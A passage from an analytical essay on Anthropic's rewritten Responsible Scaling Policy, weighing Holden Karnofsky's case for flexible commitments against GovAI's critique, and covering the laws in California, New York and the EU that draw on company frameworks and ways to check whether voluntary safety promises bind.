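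Staff generally understood the policy's next level of safeguards to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers once models reached certain thresholds, and the company's leaders thought models might well reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years. Because the target was so far out of reach, it did not create urgency. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

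The target also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring a threshold crossed, the same incentive that GovAI's researchers described. Karnofsky says he felt the pressure, though he does not think the company made an unreasonable call.

He thinks even achievable rules can misdirect effort. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in 2025 led it to concentrate on preventing theft of its models and, he worries, to neglect duller, more general security work. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may also follow its wording and ignore its purpose. For example, if a policy required 100 hours of attempts to break a model's filters, a team under pressure could spend those hours on easy attempts.

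His remedy is to publish ambitious but achievable goals and regular reports on risk, and to rely on embarrassment and performance reviews to make people meet the goals. He admits he cannot be sure this will work. He also designed the new policy, and his employer benefits from its flexibility. But his account of the pressure reflects badly on the company, which makes it more believable. The account is also an argument against unachievable rules more than against rules in general, because his example of success is a commitment the company thought it had to meet.

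### What the old commitment was for

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund accepted the rewrite on balance, but they also explain well what it gave up. Anthropic's implied promise to pause made it riskier for the company to release a model without adequate safeguards, because outsiders would have noticed the breach and regulators might have stepped in. They do not expect the same reaction if Anthropic now publishes a report concluding that the risk is unacceptably high and releases the model anyway.

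A pause would also have been a believable warning because it was expensive, and it might have moved governments or rivals to act. Karnofsky replies that in the present political climate some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that the company would look alarmist because the evidence of danger is still ambiguous. He does not rule out that a pause could be right one day, but he objects to promising one in advance, when nobody can describe the right circumstances.

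The rewrite also reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors had nothing similar. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. In a doubtful case, someone now has to argue for adding protection rather than for removing it. This is probably the most important change for anyone who worries about motivated exceptions, since the people making that argument face the same commercial pressure as before.

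GovAI fears that other companies will cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding the new reports. Karnofsky concedes that the new policy does not force a company to write a good report. He relies on outsiders to compare the reports and on employees who care about safety. He argues that a company without such employees would also drop a strict promise as soon as it began to hurt the company.

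The disagreement is therefore about whether a company will keep a voluntary promise when doing so becomes expensive. Anthropic replaced its promise before any model had triggered a pause, and Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would stop. However, Anthropic also delayed the general release of its Mythos models for months when no rule required it to. Both facts favour Karnofsky, but they come from one company whose leaders say they want to be cautious, so they are weak evidence of what a less cautious company would do.

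Some smaller promises might satisfy both sides. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or require its board to approve any release above a certain level of ability. These rules would set who decides and with what resources, without requiring anyone to predict what a test result will mean in two years.

### What the laws bind

Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have drawn on the companies' frameworks. None of the three laws sets a test score above which a release is illegal. The companies' duties mainly concern the frameworks they publish and the reasons they state.

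California's SB 53 requires a public framework and quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. In the European Union, the code of practice spells out the AI Act's duties and provides for "Safety and Security Reports". GovAI judges that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what both require. New York's RAISE Act is also built on company frameworks.

A law that holds a company to its own framework constrains the company only as much as the framework's wording does, so companies are tempted to keep their promises vague. If two developers release models with equally weak filters, but one promised a specific filter strength and the other promised only to consider appropriate safeguards, only the first has broken its framework.

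Anthropic, like OpenAI, has published a separate document for its statutory duties, which Anthropic calls a Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic can therefore rewrite its voluntary policy without necessarily changing what a regulator could enforce. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may have no legal force.

Karnofsky expects lawmakers to find it much easier to require what companies already do than something none of them does. If he is right, a legal duty to pause would become less likely if companies generally retreated from their promises to pause, and a legal duty to report would become more likely if their reports improved. He also thinks that companies cannot keep the risk low without regulation. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic should then campaign harder than it has so far for stronger rules.

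### Evidence that would settle the dispute

An organisation that logs its staff's decisions before and after they see the score, as the Boston pilot did, could also randomly assign some offices to follow the score and others to treat it as advice, then compare the results. To tell whether overrides are right 60% of the time or only half the time, it would need about 200 of them with known outcomes. A large hospital could collect that many, but an AI developer could not.

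Staff who have to log their own judgement before seeing the score may hold on to that judgement and use the score less. In the first adjustable-forecast experiment, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own, and could change it freely, ended up about 8 percentiles away from it. Those who forecast without seeing it ended up about 19 away. An organisation could limit this effect by asking for the earlier judgement in only a random sample of cases.

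An AI developer could keep a simpler log by writing down, before it tests a model, the planned release date, the planned safeguards and the results that would change either. It could deposit the document with an outside body, such as the third party that already reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, and publish it after the release. Suppose the results called for a change in four of ten releases. If the company changed its plans all four times, the results did not need to be binding. If it never did, its critics would have good grounds for demanding a binding rule.

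The same log would test Karnofsky's worry about distorted assessments. If the results kept landing just short of the line, the line was probably influencing the tests. The published accuracy of medical models shows a similar pattern, as it tends to land just above round numbers. Collecting even ten such records from one company would take several years. The effect on competitors will be visible sooner, because anyone can compare the frameworks that the other 11 companies had in February 2026 with the ones they publish next.
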